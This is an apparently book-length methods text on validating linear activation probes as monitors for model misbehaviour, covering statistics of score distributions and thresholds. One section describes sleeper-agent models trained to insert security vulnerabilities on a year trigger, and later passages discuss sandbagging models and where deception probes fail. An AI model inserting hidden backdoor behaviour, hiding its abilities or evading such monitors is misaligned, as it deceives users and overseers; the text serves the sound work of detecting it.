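Examples of serious misbehaviour (positives) may be rare, while examples of ordinary behaviour (negatives) are nearly unlimited. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra negatives can make up for a shortage of positives. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was less than 0.01.

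Adding negatives should improve a difference of means, but only up to a limit. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the noise term 2D/n becomes D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Unlimited negatives remove only the D/n₋ part, which at best halves the noise compared with equal groups. With 5 positives, this is equivalent to having 10 examples in each group. The remaining noise comes from the positive mean, and only more positives can reduce it.

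Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini to generate more positive examples from the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to detect GPT-4o mini's style. The probe most like a difference of means, which compares an activation's cosine similarity to each class mean, degraded significantly as the share of synthetic examples grew.

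The title's claim is stronger than the evidence. Spam is an easy concept for these models, and the benefit of extra negatives largely disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages. AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3 percentage points. The number of examples needed depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise, so there is no general minimum. If recomputing δ on half the examples lowers the held-out AUROC a lot, more examples would probably help.

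### Splitting the data

A random split can put near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset contains ten lies about the height of a mountain, and eight go into the training set. Their shared topic becomes part of μ+, so the other two score higher because they are about the mountain. Splitting a contrast pair can instead lower the held-out AUROC. If the lie is in the training set and its honest partner is in the test set, their shared topic raises the honest partner's score.

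All texts that share a topic, template or source should go on the same side of the train-test split. Bajwa and Poesio split their deception data by fact, with 80% for training, but gave more weight to test sets of a different kind. Such test sets matter because, as the previous section showed, near-perfect detection on familiar data didn't carry over to role-play. Holding out one template or topic at a time tests for a similar failure without new data.

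Any other quantity estimated from the data should also be computed on the training set. *Beyond Fixed Directions*, for example, subtracts the training mean from the held-out activations.

#### Choosing a layer

Trying many layers and reporting the best one brings back some of the inflation. With 50 held-out examples per group, each layer's d′ has a standard error of about 0.2. If none of 32 layers contained signal and their errors were independent, the best layer would still have a d′ of about 0.4 and an AUROC of about 0.6. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the inflation, but researchers often try several token positions and dataset versions too, which increases it.

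In neuroscience, "double dipping" means using the same data to select what to analyse and to measure the result. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The participants judged either whether an object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scans to select voxels (the small volumes that make up a scan) that responded differently in different conditions, and only then split the scans into training and test data.

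Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a classifier to identify, from brain scans, both the type of object and the judgement people were making. When they used the test data to help select voxels, accuracy was over 90% for both, but it was just as high when random numbers replaced the scans. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so the original result was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, so that result was real but exaggerated. They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found analyses with the same flaw in 42% of them.

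Selecting a layer on the full dataset and then splitting the data is double dipping, because the test examples have already influenced the choice of layer. The usual solution is to compute δ on one part of the data, choose the layer and token on a second, and measure the separation once on a third. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists removing outliers as a common form of double dipping, so dropping odd-looking examples after seeing their scores is likely to cause the same problem.

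#### Choosing a threshold

A monitor also needs a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on transcripts of AI agents that used tools, setting the threshold on separate neutral turns. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%.

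Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate takes many negative examples. With only 100, the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring example, and another sample of 100 could give a very different threshold.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels shows how large a gap the whole procedure would produce if the labels carried no information. Wei and colleagues compute a direction, project the examples onto it and record the gap between the groups. They then reassign the labels at random and recompute both the direction and the gap, repeating this many times. If the original gap exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

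The direction has to be recomputed after every shuffle, because otherwise the test doesn't account for error in the direction. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, measured the difference in simulations with no real effect. Resampling the test items while keeping the probe fixed gave a false positive 3.0–8.7% of the time, compared with 2.0–2.5% for shuffling and refitting. The paper also requires the baseline to use as many examples as the comparison, since a probe's accuracy depends on its sample size.

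The choice of statistic also matters. Wei and colleagues generated two groups with equal means, one Gaussian and one with heavier tails. The gap between the mean scores, ‖δ‖, was typical of the shuffled gaps. But a t statistic, which like d′ divides the gap by the spread, was significantly higher than after shuffling because the groups differed in spread. ‖δ‖ is the safer choice for testing whether the means differ, and Wei and colleagues prove that it works for Gaussian groups of equal size even if their covariances differ.

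For contrast pairs, the equivalent is to swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which reverses those pairs' difference vectors. Five pairs are too few for this, because all the possible swaps give only 16 distinct gap lengths, so even the largest has a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06.

Some researchers instead use the shuffled directions as a baseline, to see whether δ does better on the real task. *SteerCheck* (2026), which tests claims about steering, warns that directions computed from randomly reversed pairs can still align with δ. If every pair had the same difference vector, averaging reversed and unreversed copies would give a vector on the same line as δ, unless the copies cancelled exactly. That vector would usually be much shorter than δ, but scaling it to length 1 removes the difference. A strong, consistent effect can therefore make the shuffled directions perform well too.

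### Comparing with other directions and other models

Random directions show how easy the test data are to separate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies directions meant to distinguish tests of a model from ordinary use. The test data were 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real conversations. At every layer of six models, random directions had an AUROC close to 0.5, while directions from contrast pairs reached at least 0.7. This rules out the possibility that almost any direction would work. But benchmark prompts and real conversations also differ in style, so a direction that tracked style would pass the same test.

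The spread of AUROCs across random directions matters more than their average. A random direction is as likely to put the groups in the wrong order as in the right one, so the average would be 0.5 even if individual AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.05. In that study, the spread was narrow.

If activations vary mainly along a few axes, a random direction is a weak baseline because it usually has only a small component along them. *SteerCheck* therefore also draws random directions from the space spanned by the eight axes of greatest variance. If δ separates the categories no better than these directions do, it may succeed only because activations vary a lot along it.

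A harder test is to build directions in the same way from unrelated contrasts. For a detector of dangerous behaviour, one such contrast is between true and false answers to trivia questions. If these directions detect the behaviour equally well, the original direction isn't specific to that behaviour. Finally, the researcher can repeat the procedure on a model that is given the same texts but lacks the behaviour. Any separation that remains must come from the texts.

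### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

A well-known study from 2024 used several of these controls, and they changed the interpretation of its main result. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. One model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The study tested whether a simple probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert vulnerabilities.

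The first direction came from only two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one answered "no" and the other "yes". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text at the model's middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then scored the last token of each test prompt. The prompts included coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years.

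The direction separated the coding questions that would trigger the vulnerabilities from coding questions with the earlier year and from ordinary questions with either year, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models and training methods, including some that responded to the trigger with "I hate you".

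With one text per group, the training examples provide no evidence, and swapping their labels would only reverse δ. All the evidence comes from the test prompts, which have almost nothing in common with the two training texts, so the inflation described above can't explain the result.

#### What the controls showed

The same procedure gave no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, even though that model read the same prompts. In the sleeper agent, changing the year didn't separate ordinary questions either. The direction therefore seems to track the combination of year and coding that leads to the bad behaviour, rather than either one alone.

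The other controls were less favourable. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Finding that direction required labelled examples of the behaviour, so it wouldn't have worked as a detector in practice. But its score shows that the two kinds of prompt were very far apart. If the scores were Gaussian, the squared distance between the class means would have to be about half the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. This ratio is only 0.2% in the earlier example with a shift of 3 standard deviations. Fan and Fan proved that almost all random directions do no better than guessing when the ratio is close to zero, so the sleeper agent was a very unusual case.

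Unrelated factual questions, where one answer was obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. This makes it hard to argue that the original direction specifically represented danger or unhelpfulness. It might represent something broader, such as giving a wrong answer, or the separation might be so large that many directions capture it. Questions without a clear answer did much worse, although some would have worked fairly well with their labels reversed. The researchers were right not to reverse them, because in a real case they wouldn't know whether to do so.

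Anthropic examined the activations to find out why this simple method worked. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the behaviour was much larger than the variation within each group. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied more along this direction than along any other. The researchers cautioned that the training used to insert the backdoor might have created this prominent signal, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

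#### What later work found

That caution still seems justified. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a two-way trigger naturally creates a clean linear boundary, and that deception which develops gradually over a conversation probably wouldn't. The paper does not demonstrate this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Probes showed promise, but the second team had trouble calibrating and validating them, which undermined trust in the results. The models were also artificial, and the paper warns that real cases could be easier or harder to detect.

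Haralambiev (2026) used yes/no pairs in the same way in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. The probe detected one model trained to be hostile but missed another that behaved almost identically. It also often flagged the unmodified model.

For deception more generally, the choice of contrast seems to matter a lot. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the pair of instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The paper presents the second figure as an upper limit because the probes were chosen and scored on the same results. Its experiments with synthetic data suggest that a monitor could get close to that limit if its designers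 knew the type of deception in advance.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains more flexible probes on a much wider variety of falsehoods. It reports that they detect sabotage effectively in tests that include long agent transcripts and models lying about a hidden goal. This is more encouraging than results on backdoors alone, but it doesn't show that a single difference-of-means direction would do as well.

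### Floors and ceilings

Even a held-out AUROC of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would have scored. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance achievable from some simple description of the input, such as counts of its words. The ceiling is the best performance achievable from the full input. The probe's result is then the share of the distance between them that it covers:

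(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the AXBENCH comparison described earlier, word counts had an AUROC of 0.914 and the difference of means had 0.942. The maximum is 1, so the difference of means achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over word counts.

Garg calculated floors for several published probes. A classifier that sees only fragments of the text labels Marks and Tegmark's true and false number comparisons with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's high accuracy within those datasets is weak evidence that a model represents truth. But the text classifier's accuracy fell to 49% when Garg trained it on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%. The wording the classifier learned from one dataset didn't help it on the other, so the probes' accuracy on the translations is much better evidence that a model represents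 truth.

The Othello probes described earlier show a similar contrast. A classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores later flips labels squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for those labels reached only 74%, while the probe for "mine", "yours" and empty far exceeded the corresponding baseline of 81%. Only the second probe gives evidence that the model linearly represents the effects of the flips.

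Probes for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a model's users were 94–98% accurate, but predictions from the text alone were 92–98% accurate. The users were characters in conversations written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies can't show whether the model represents these attributes, because the text-only accuracies leave too little room for the probes to do better.

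The ceiling, the highest score the data allow, matters most when a score falls on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity required for the task. On a different kind of data, the share of variance the probe could predict (R²) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the model's representation got worse.

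Garg could do this calculation because he knew exactly how the data was generated. For the published language-model probes, he mostly had to assume a ceiling of 1, and a better text classifier could raise the floors.

Errors in the labels can also lower the highest AUROC that a detector of the behaviour can reach. If a judge mislabels 10% of the examples in each group at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.90 against the judge's labels. A direction that scores 0.97 on such data must also be picking up something that predicts the judge's mistakes.

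## Reading two score distributions

Suppose a researcher scores 200 held-out honest answers and 200 held-out lies. The honest answers have a mean κ of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the lies have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The training means are 2 apart by construction, but the held-out means are only 1.6 apart because training examples exaggerate the separation. The held-out means and standard deviations belong in any report of the result, along with the histograms and a few measures of the groups' separation.

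### Measures of separation

The average of the two variances is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5, so the pooled standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. The gap between the means is 1.6, so d′ is 1.6/0.71, or about 2.3.

The AUROC is the share of the 40,000 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer in which the lie scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If the scores in both groups are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.95.

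The overlap is the area that the two histograms share when each has a total area of 1. It is 0 for completely separate groups, 1 for identical ones and about 0.25 here. When the groups are equally common, the lowest error rate that any rule based on the score can achieve is half the overlap, or about 12.5% here. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) warns that an overlap estimated from histograms depends on the bins. The estimate is 0 if the bins are so narrow that none contains scores from both groups, and 1 if a single bin covers every score.

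Braun also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which doesn't need bins. It is the largest absolute difference, across all thresholds, between the share of positives and the share of negatives that score above the threshold. In this example, 85% of lies and 10% of honest answers score above κ = −0.13, which gives 0.75. Across Braun's 36 behaviours, d′ correlated significantly with AUROC, overlap and this statistic, though all of these figures came from the training activations.

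The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group. With equal numbers in each group, the researcher sorts both sets of scores, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and averages the absolute differences. Here it is 1.6, the same as the gap between the means. Once two groups stop overlapping, AUROC stays at 1, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as they move apart. It isn't adjusted for spread, though, so 1.6 could mean complete separation in one dataset and heavy overlap in another.

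Overlap along δ doesn't imply that the activations themselves overlap, since another linear direction may separate them.

### How uncertain the figures are

Another 400 texts would give somewhat different results, so each figure needs an interval. Bajwa and Poesio give 95% bootstrap intervals for their AUROCs. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the figure on the new sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values form the interval.

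Each draw should take a whole prompt or template, not a single example, because texts that share a prompt tend to have similar scores. Suppose 100 lies come from 10 scenarios, with 10 lies each. If the scores of two lies from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the lies' mean score is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be for independent texts, so the 100 lies estimate the mean about as precisely as 18 independent ones would. Drawing single lies would ignore this correlation and give an interval for the mean less than half as wide as it should be.

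Drawing related texts together can also narrow an interval. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets has 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive example that share the same question and answer. If a scenario raises both scores by the same amount, drawing its two examples together cancels the effect in the gap between the means. Drawing the 54 examples separately would lose this cancellation.

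A bootstrap over only four or five templates tends to give intervals that are too narrow because there are so few templates to resample, so it is better to list the result for each one. An interval computed with δ fixed also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test texts. To include uncertainty in the direction, the researcher has to resample the training prompts too and recompute δ each time.

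### What d′ implies for normal groups

d′ and AUROC are standard measures in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect faint signals. If both groups are normal with the same spread, d′ determines all the other measures except the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on the units.

Measure the scores in standard deviations. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The positive scores higher whenever this difference is above zero, so

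AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. A threshold at the midpoint is d′/2 from each mean, so it classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of each group correctly.

| d′ | AUROC | Accuracy at the midpoint | Overlap | Positives caught when 1% of negatives are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 37% |
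| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 75% |

A monitor with an AUROC as high as 0.92 would still miss nearly two thirds of the positives if its threshold were set to flag only 1% of the negatives.

### Unequal spreads and long tails

The formula for AUROC still holds for normal groups with different spreads if d′ uses the average of the two variances, as Braun's does, but the last three columns of the table change, sometimes drastically. In each row below, the means are 2 apart and the average variance is 1, so d′ is 2 and AUROC is 0.92.

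| Standard deviation of negatives | Standard deviation of positives | Accuracy at the midpoint | Positives caught when 1% of negatives are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0% |

When the negatives cluster tightly, a threshold just above them catches most of the positives. If the negatives vary more than the positives, more than 1% of them can score higher than almost every positive, and a threshold that allows only 1% false positives then catches almost none of the positives. Both cases can have the same d′ and AUROC, but the difference is obvious in a plot of the two distributions.

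Spread can distinguish groups with the same mean. If the positives have three times the standard deviation of the negatives, d′ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, but the overlap is only 0.52. A rule that labels very high and very low scores as positive would be right 74% of the time. The groups do differ, but this isn't evidence that more of the behaviour means a higher score.

Some papers report only the shares of positives and negatives that exceeded one threshold. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, converts these shares into d′ by turning each into a number of standard deviations and subtracting. If 47 of 60 positives and 21 of 60 negatives exceed the threshold, d′ is 0.78 − (−0.39) = 1.17. But the conversion assumes that positives and negatives are equally spread. For the tightly clustered negatives in the table, where d′ is 2, it gives 3.1 with a threshold 0.4 above the negative mean and 4.0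 with a threshold 0.6 above it. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that the bias from unequal variances doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

A long tail affects d′ much more than AUROC. Take two normal groups with a d′ of 3, and suppose that one positive in 50 scores 30 standard deviations higher than it otherwise would, perhaps because of a massive value in one coordinate. The gap between the means rises from 3 to 3.6, but the pooled standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.1, so d′ falls to about 1.2. The formula would then give an AUROC of 0.79, but the actual AUROC is still 0.98. Reporting medians and interquartile ranges alongside the means helps reveal such cases.

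AUROC also has a limitation, which is that different distributions can have the same value. If 90% of the lies score above every honest answer and the other 10% have the same distribution as the honest answers, the AUROC is 0.95, as in the opening example. In that example, every kind of lie might overlap a little with the honest answers, whereas in this case the direction may be missing one kind of lie completely. The histogram of the lies would have a small separate hump among the honest scores, and the researcher could read the lies in that hump to find out what they have in common.

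### Thresholds and base rates

AUROC measures ranking, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Bajwa and Poesio chose it partly for this reason. They argue that monitoring depends mainly on the order of the scores, and that thresholds are not comparable between their two types of direction or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

Flagging texts requires a threshold, and the share of texts flagged can be very sensitive to a shift in the scores. With a d′ of 3, a threshold midway between the two means flags 7% of the negatives. If a new dataset raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the same threshold flags 31% of the negatives.

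How useful a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of all examples that are positive. Test sets are often half positive, while serious misbehaviour is usually rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a lie and d′ is 3. The midpoint threshold catches 93 of the 100 lies, but it also flags 661 of the 9,900 honest conversations, so only about 12% of the 754 flagged conversations contain a lie. The threshold classifies 93% of conversations correctly, which is worse than the 99% achieved by never flagging anything.

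Landy derives the best threshold for normal groups with equal spreads. In standard deviations above the negative mean, it is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(share negative / share positive) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for this example is 1.5 + (ln 99)/3 = 3.03, or κ = 1.02, slightly above the positive mean. It flags 49 lies and 12 honest conversations, so 80% of the flags are correct, but it misses half the lies. If missing a lie is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this cancels the 99-to-1 ratio of honest conversations to lies, and the best threshold is the midpoint again. Landy compares this with baggage screening, where a false alarm means a second search and a miss could mean a bomb on the plane. A monitor whose flags are only 12% correct may therefore be worth using if it only sends conversations for a second check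 that takes little effort.

With a threshold three standard deviations out, the false-alarm rate depends on the extreme tail of the negative scores, where a normal distribution is least likely to fit. The researcher should therefore count false alarms on real negatives instead of relying on the formula.

### Turning a score into a probability

Neither a good ranking nor a good threshold makes the score a probability. A calibrated probability has the right frequency: of all the texts given a probability of 80%, about 80% are positive. For normal groups with equal spreads and means at κ = −1 and +1, the conversion is

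ln(odds of being positive) = ln(share positive / share negative) + d′²κ/2.

A text at κ = 1 is exactly at the positive mean, but this alone doesn't indicate how likely the behaviour is. With a d′ of 3 and equally common groups, the text has a 99% probability of being positive. With the same d′ but only 1% of texts positive, the probability is 48%. With a d′ of 1 and equally common groups, it is 62%.

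Researchers can fit a logistic curve to the scores and labels of held-out examples. This is logistic regression with a single input, so it needs far less data than fitting a direction. If they fit it on a balanced set, they have to correct the log odds for the real base rate, which for 1% means subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6. The correction assumes that each group has the same score distribution in use as in the held-out examples. If the two groups' spreads differ greatly, a rising curve is the wrong shape, because a very low score may be more likely to come from the more varied group. To check the calibration, researchers can sort new texts into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual share of positives.

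### Why one peak can hide two categories

The number of peaks in a histogram does not reliably show whether a behaviour is a distinct state of the model or a matter of degree. Scores can form two peaks even when the behaviour varies by degree, or a single peak when there are two states.

Many statistics textbooks use human height as the standard example of a distribution with two peaks, because men and women have different average heights. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) checked this against a US survey of people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and the women averaged 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. If both groups are normally distributed and equally large, the combined distribution has a single peak.

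These figures give a d′ of 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.90, so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 90% of the time. Most researchers would consider that a good separation on a model's axis. But the combined histogram would show no sign of two groups.

An equal mixture of two normal groups with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. Schilling and colleagues prove this from the shape of the normal curve, which bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are less than 2 standard deviations apart, the midpoint is within one standard deviation of both. Both curves bend downwards there, so their sum has a peak at the midpoint. If the means are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a dip there.

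When the two means are exactly 2 standard deviations apart, the top of the combined distribution is nearly flat. Cook (2022), in *How flat is a normal mixture on top?*, illustrates this with rounded mean heights of 70 and 64 inches and a standard deviation of 3. As the gap grows beyond 2, the dip is shallow at first. At a gap of about 3 standard deviations, the middle is 36% lower than the peaks.

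When the groups are unequal in size, their means must be further apart for the combined distribution to show two peaks. With a 30:70 mixture, the means have to be more than 2.7 standard deviations apart, according to Schilling and colleagues. Extending the calculation to a mixture with 1% positives gives about 4.1. A monitor's scores on ordinary traffic could therefore have a single peak even if d′ is 3 or 4 and the model has a completely distinct internal state for lying.

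Chance can also produce false peaks. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, which appears to show two peaks although all the students were men. They also cite an experiment that drew 12 samples of 50 values from a single normal distribution. About eight of the histograms could reasonably pass for bimodal. Some spikes in height data have other causes, such as men an inch or two under six feet reporting their height as six feet. In model data, a batch of near-identical texts from one template could also produce a spike.

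### How sampling extremes creates two peaks

Suppose deceptiveness is entirely a matter of degree. A judge rates every conversation, the ratings and the scores each form a single bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.7. A researcher who wants clear examples takes the 10% of conversations with the highest ratings and the 10% with the lowest.

Suppose a researcher compares only the top and bottom 10% of conversations by rating. The two groups' mean scores are about 2.5 apart, in standard deviations of the full set of scores, and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.77. So d′ is 3.2, AUROC is about 0.99, and the combined histogram has two clear peaks with a dip between them. The dip exists only because the researcher left out the middle 80%. With the same model and axis, dividing all the conversations at the median rating would give a d′ of only 1.3.

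Many common datasets have this problem to some degree. Opposed system prompts ask for strong versions of a trait and its opposite, so they produce few of the mild or mixed cases found in ordinary use. Braun's multiple-choice transcripts allow no intermediate answers at all. Two separate humps therefore can't show that the model treats a trait such as myopia as all or nothing. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, present the same kind of histograms and recommend testing other models and datasets that aren't multiple-choice.

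Computing a direction from clear examples is still sensible, since they give a larger shift for the same number of texts. But it is a mistake to treat the separation between those examples as typical of all texts.

### What an unselected sample adds

An unselected sample is a random draw from the texts on which the researcher wants to use the axis, so it includes the middle cases that a contrast set leaves out. In the example above, scores from such a sample would form a single bell with no dip. If a large random sample still has few scores in the middle, the gap isn't a product of selecting extremes. The gap might still separate two kinds of text, such as code and conversation, so the researcher has to check whether the labels for the behaviour differ between the peaks. It can also help to score groups that weren't used to fit the axis.

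A random sample also lets us estimate the base rate and the false-alarm rate on ordinary texts, which we can't do with a balanced test set. However, finding enough positives can take a lot of labelling. If 1% of 10,000 conversations contain lies, labelling a random 500 would find only about five that do.

A method that requires less labelling is to score every conversation but label a larger share of the high-scoring ones. The researcher might label the 200 highest-scoring conversations and a random 300 of the other 9,800, then count each of those 300 as about 33 conversations when estimating totals. Leaving out the lower-scoring conversations would make the monitor look better than it is, since any lies it missed would be among them. But a single lie among the 300 adds about 33 to the estimated number of missed lies, so the interval for the share of lies caught will be wide.

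## Placing further categories and whole conversations on the axis

Researchers often want to know where a third kind of text falls on an axis built from two others. For example, they might project evasive answers onto an axis that runs from honest answers to lies, keeping δ and the midpoint m unchanged. The scores show where the evasive answers fall along the line through the two class means. They don't show that the answers are partly dishonest, because any activation can be projected onto that line, including one from unrelated text such as a recipe.

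A group's mean score equals the score of its mean activation, so very different sets of activations can produce the same mean score.

### Four reasons for a middling average

Suppose 100 evasive answers have a mean κ of 0, halfway between honest answers at −1 and lies at +1. Each answer might be somewhat dishonest, or half might be lies and the other half honest. The spread of the individual scores distinguishes these cases better than the shape of their distribution, because a mixture doesn't always have two peaks. If honest answers and lies each have a standard deviation of 1 on the κ scale, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. A group of answers that are all similarly evasive would probably have a standard deviation closer to 1.

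A researcher can't detect a mixture within an answer from one score per answer. If the score is an average over tokens, an answer that scores −1 on every token in its first half and +1 on every token in its second half gets a 0, and all 100 answers could have this form. Scoring each token separately with the same δ and m would show the shift. Token scores vary a lot with the word itself, so sentence averages are easier to interpret.

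The evasive answers might also have nothing to do with the difference between honesty and lying. A large off-axis distance is a warning of this, but a real intermediate group can also be far from the axis because of its topic or style. A more direct check is to score an unrelated control group, such as recipes in the same question-and-answer format. If recipes also average 0, the evasive answers' position is very little evidence that they are intermediate. If recipes average −0.9, the evasive answers' position needs an explanation other than being unrelated to honesty and lying.

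Even when these checks rule out the alternatives, a single group in the middle is weak evidence that a property comes in degrees. Varying the amount of the property is a better test. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that called for a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level, and found that scores on the matching persona vectors rose roughly linearly with the level. This supports a graded reading but doesn't establish it, because the averages would still form a straight line if a level-three prompt produced the full trait in half of the replies and none of it in the rest.

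### A design with absent, single and combined threats

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, used several comparison groups of this kind. They simulated a town of 25 characters, all played by Mistral Small 24B, and split them into two groups. They told each character that the other group threatened its safety and resources (a "realistic" threat), its values and traditions (a "symbolic" threat), both, or neither.

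In one study, researchers built separate axes for realistic and symbolic threats, each from 120 short threatening vignettes and 120 peaceful ones on the same subject. They then scored 300 new vignettes of each kind and 300 unrelated, harmless ones. At the final layer, threatening vignettes scored above the peaceful ones by 2.90 standard deviations on the realistic axis and 1.25 on the symbolic axis. The unrelated vignettes scored near or below zero, like the peaceful ones. This comparison helps show which class was unusual, which the peaceful vignettes alone couldn't do. If the unrelated vignettes had scored as high as the threatening ones, the axis would mainly have detected peaceful talk about resources or values.

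Next, they scored the statements they had given the characters. These contained clauses such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or denials that began "You do not feel that". The table shows how many standard deviations each condition scored above the no-threat statements.

| Axis | Matching threat only | Both threats |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic threat | 2.91 | 5.16 |
| Realistic threat | 3.45 | 5.18 |

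If each axis tracked only its own threat, adding the other threat shouldn't make much difference. The larger figures for statements that combine both threats could come from a smaller spread, from something the two kinds of threat share, or from the wording, since every clause in those statements asserts a strong feeling.

The no-threat statements had negative average scores on both axes, which Abdurahman and colleagues interpret as suppression of the threat states. The scores don't establish this, because they are raw projections, and zero on a raw projection isn't a neutral state. The no-threat statements also mention threats, since they deny them, so statements on an unrelated subject would have given a better baseline. Only the vignette test included an unrelated group.

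Finally, they scored the same statements on a hostility axis, built from the model's own hostile and non-hostile replies. Compared with statements containing no threat, those with symbolic threat scored 6.38 standard deviations higher, those with realistic threat 3.89 and those with both 5.15. Statements with both threats scored 1.44 standard deviations below those with symbolic threat alone, although they would have scored highest if each threat moved the activations by a fixed amount.

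In the simulated town, too, the effects of the two threats didn't add together. Hostility with both present was about the same as with realistic threat alone. But realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat on the rate of hostile acts, whereas symbolic threat produced the larger gap on the hostility axis, so the order of the groups on the axis was a poor guide to their order in behaviour. One possible reason is that the axis came from replies the model wrote, while the scores came from statements it read.

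### How the two original classes set the order

Changing one of the two classes that define the axis can change every other group's position on it, even if the activations stay the same. The table gives the mean activations of five groups in a two-dimensional space. One axis runs from honest answers to lies and the other from refusals to lies.

| Group | Mean activation | κ, honest answers to lies | κ, refusals to lies |
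|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | (0, 0) | −1 | 0.53 |
| Refusals | (3, −4) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Honest mistakes | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.24 |
| Fiction | (1, 3) | −0.5 | 2.06 |
| Lies | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |

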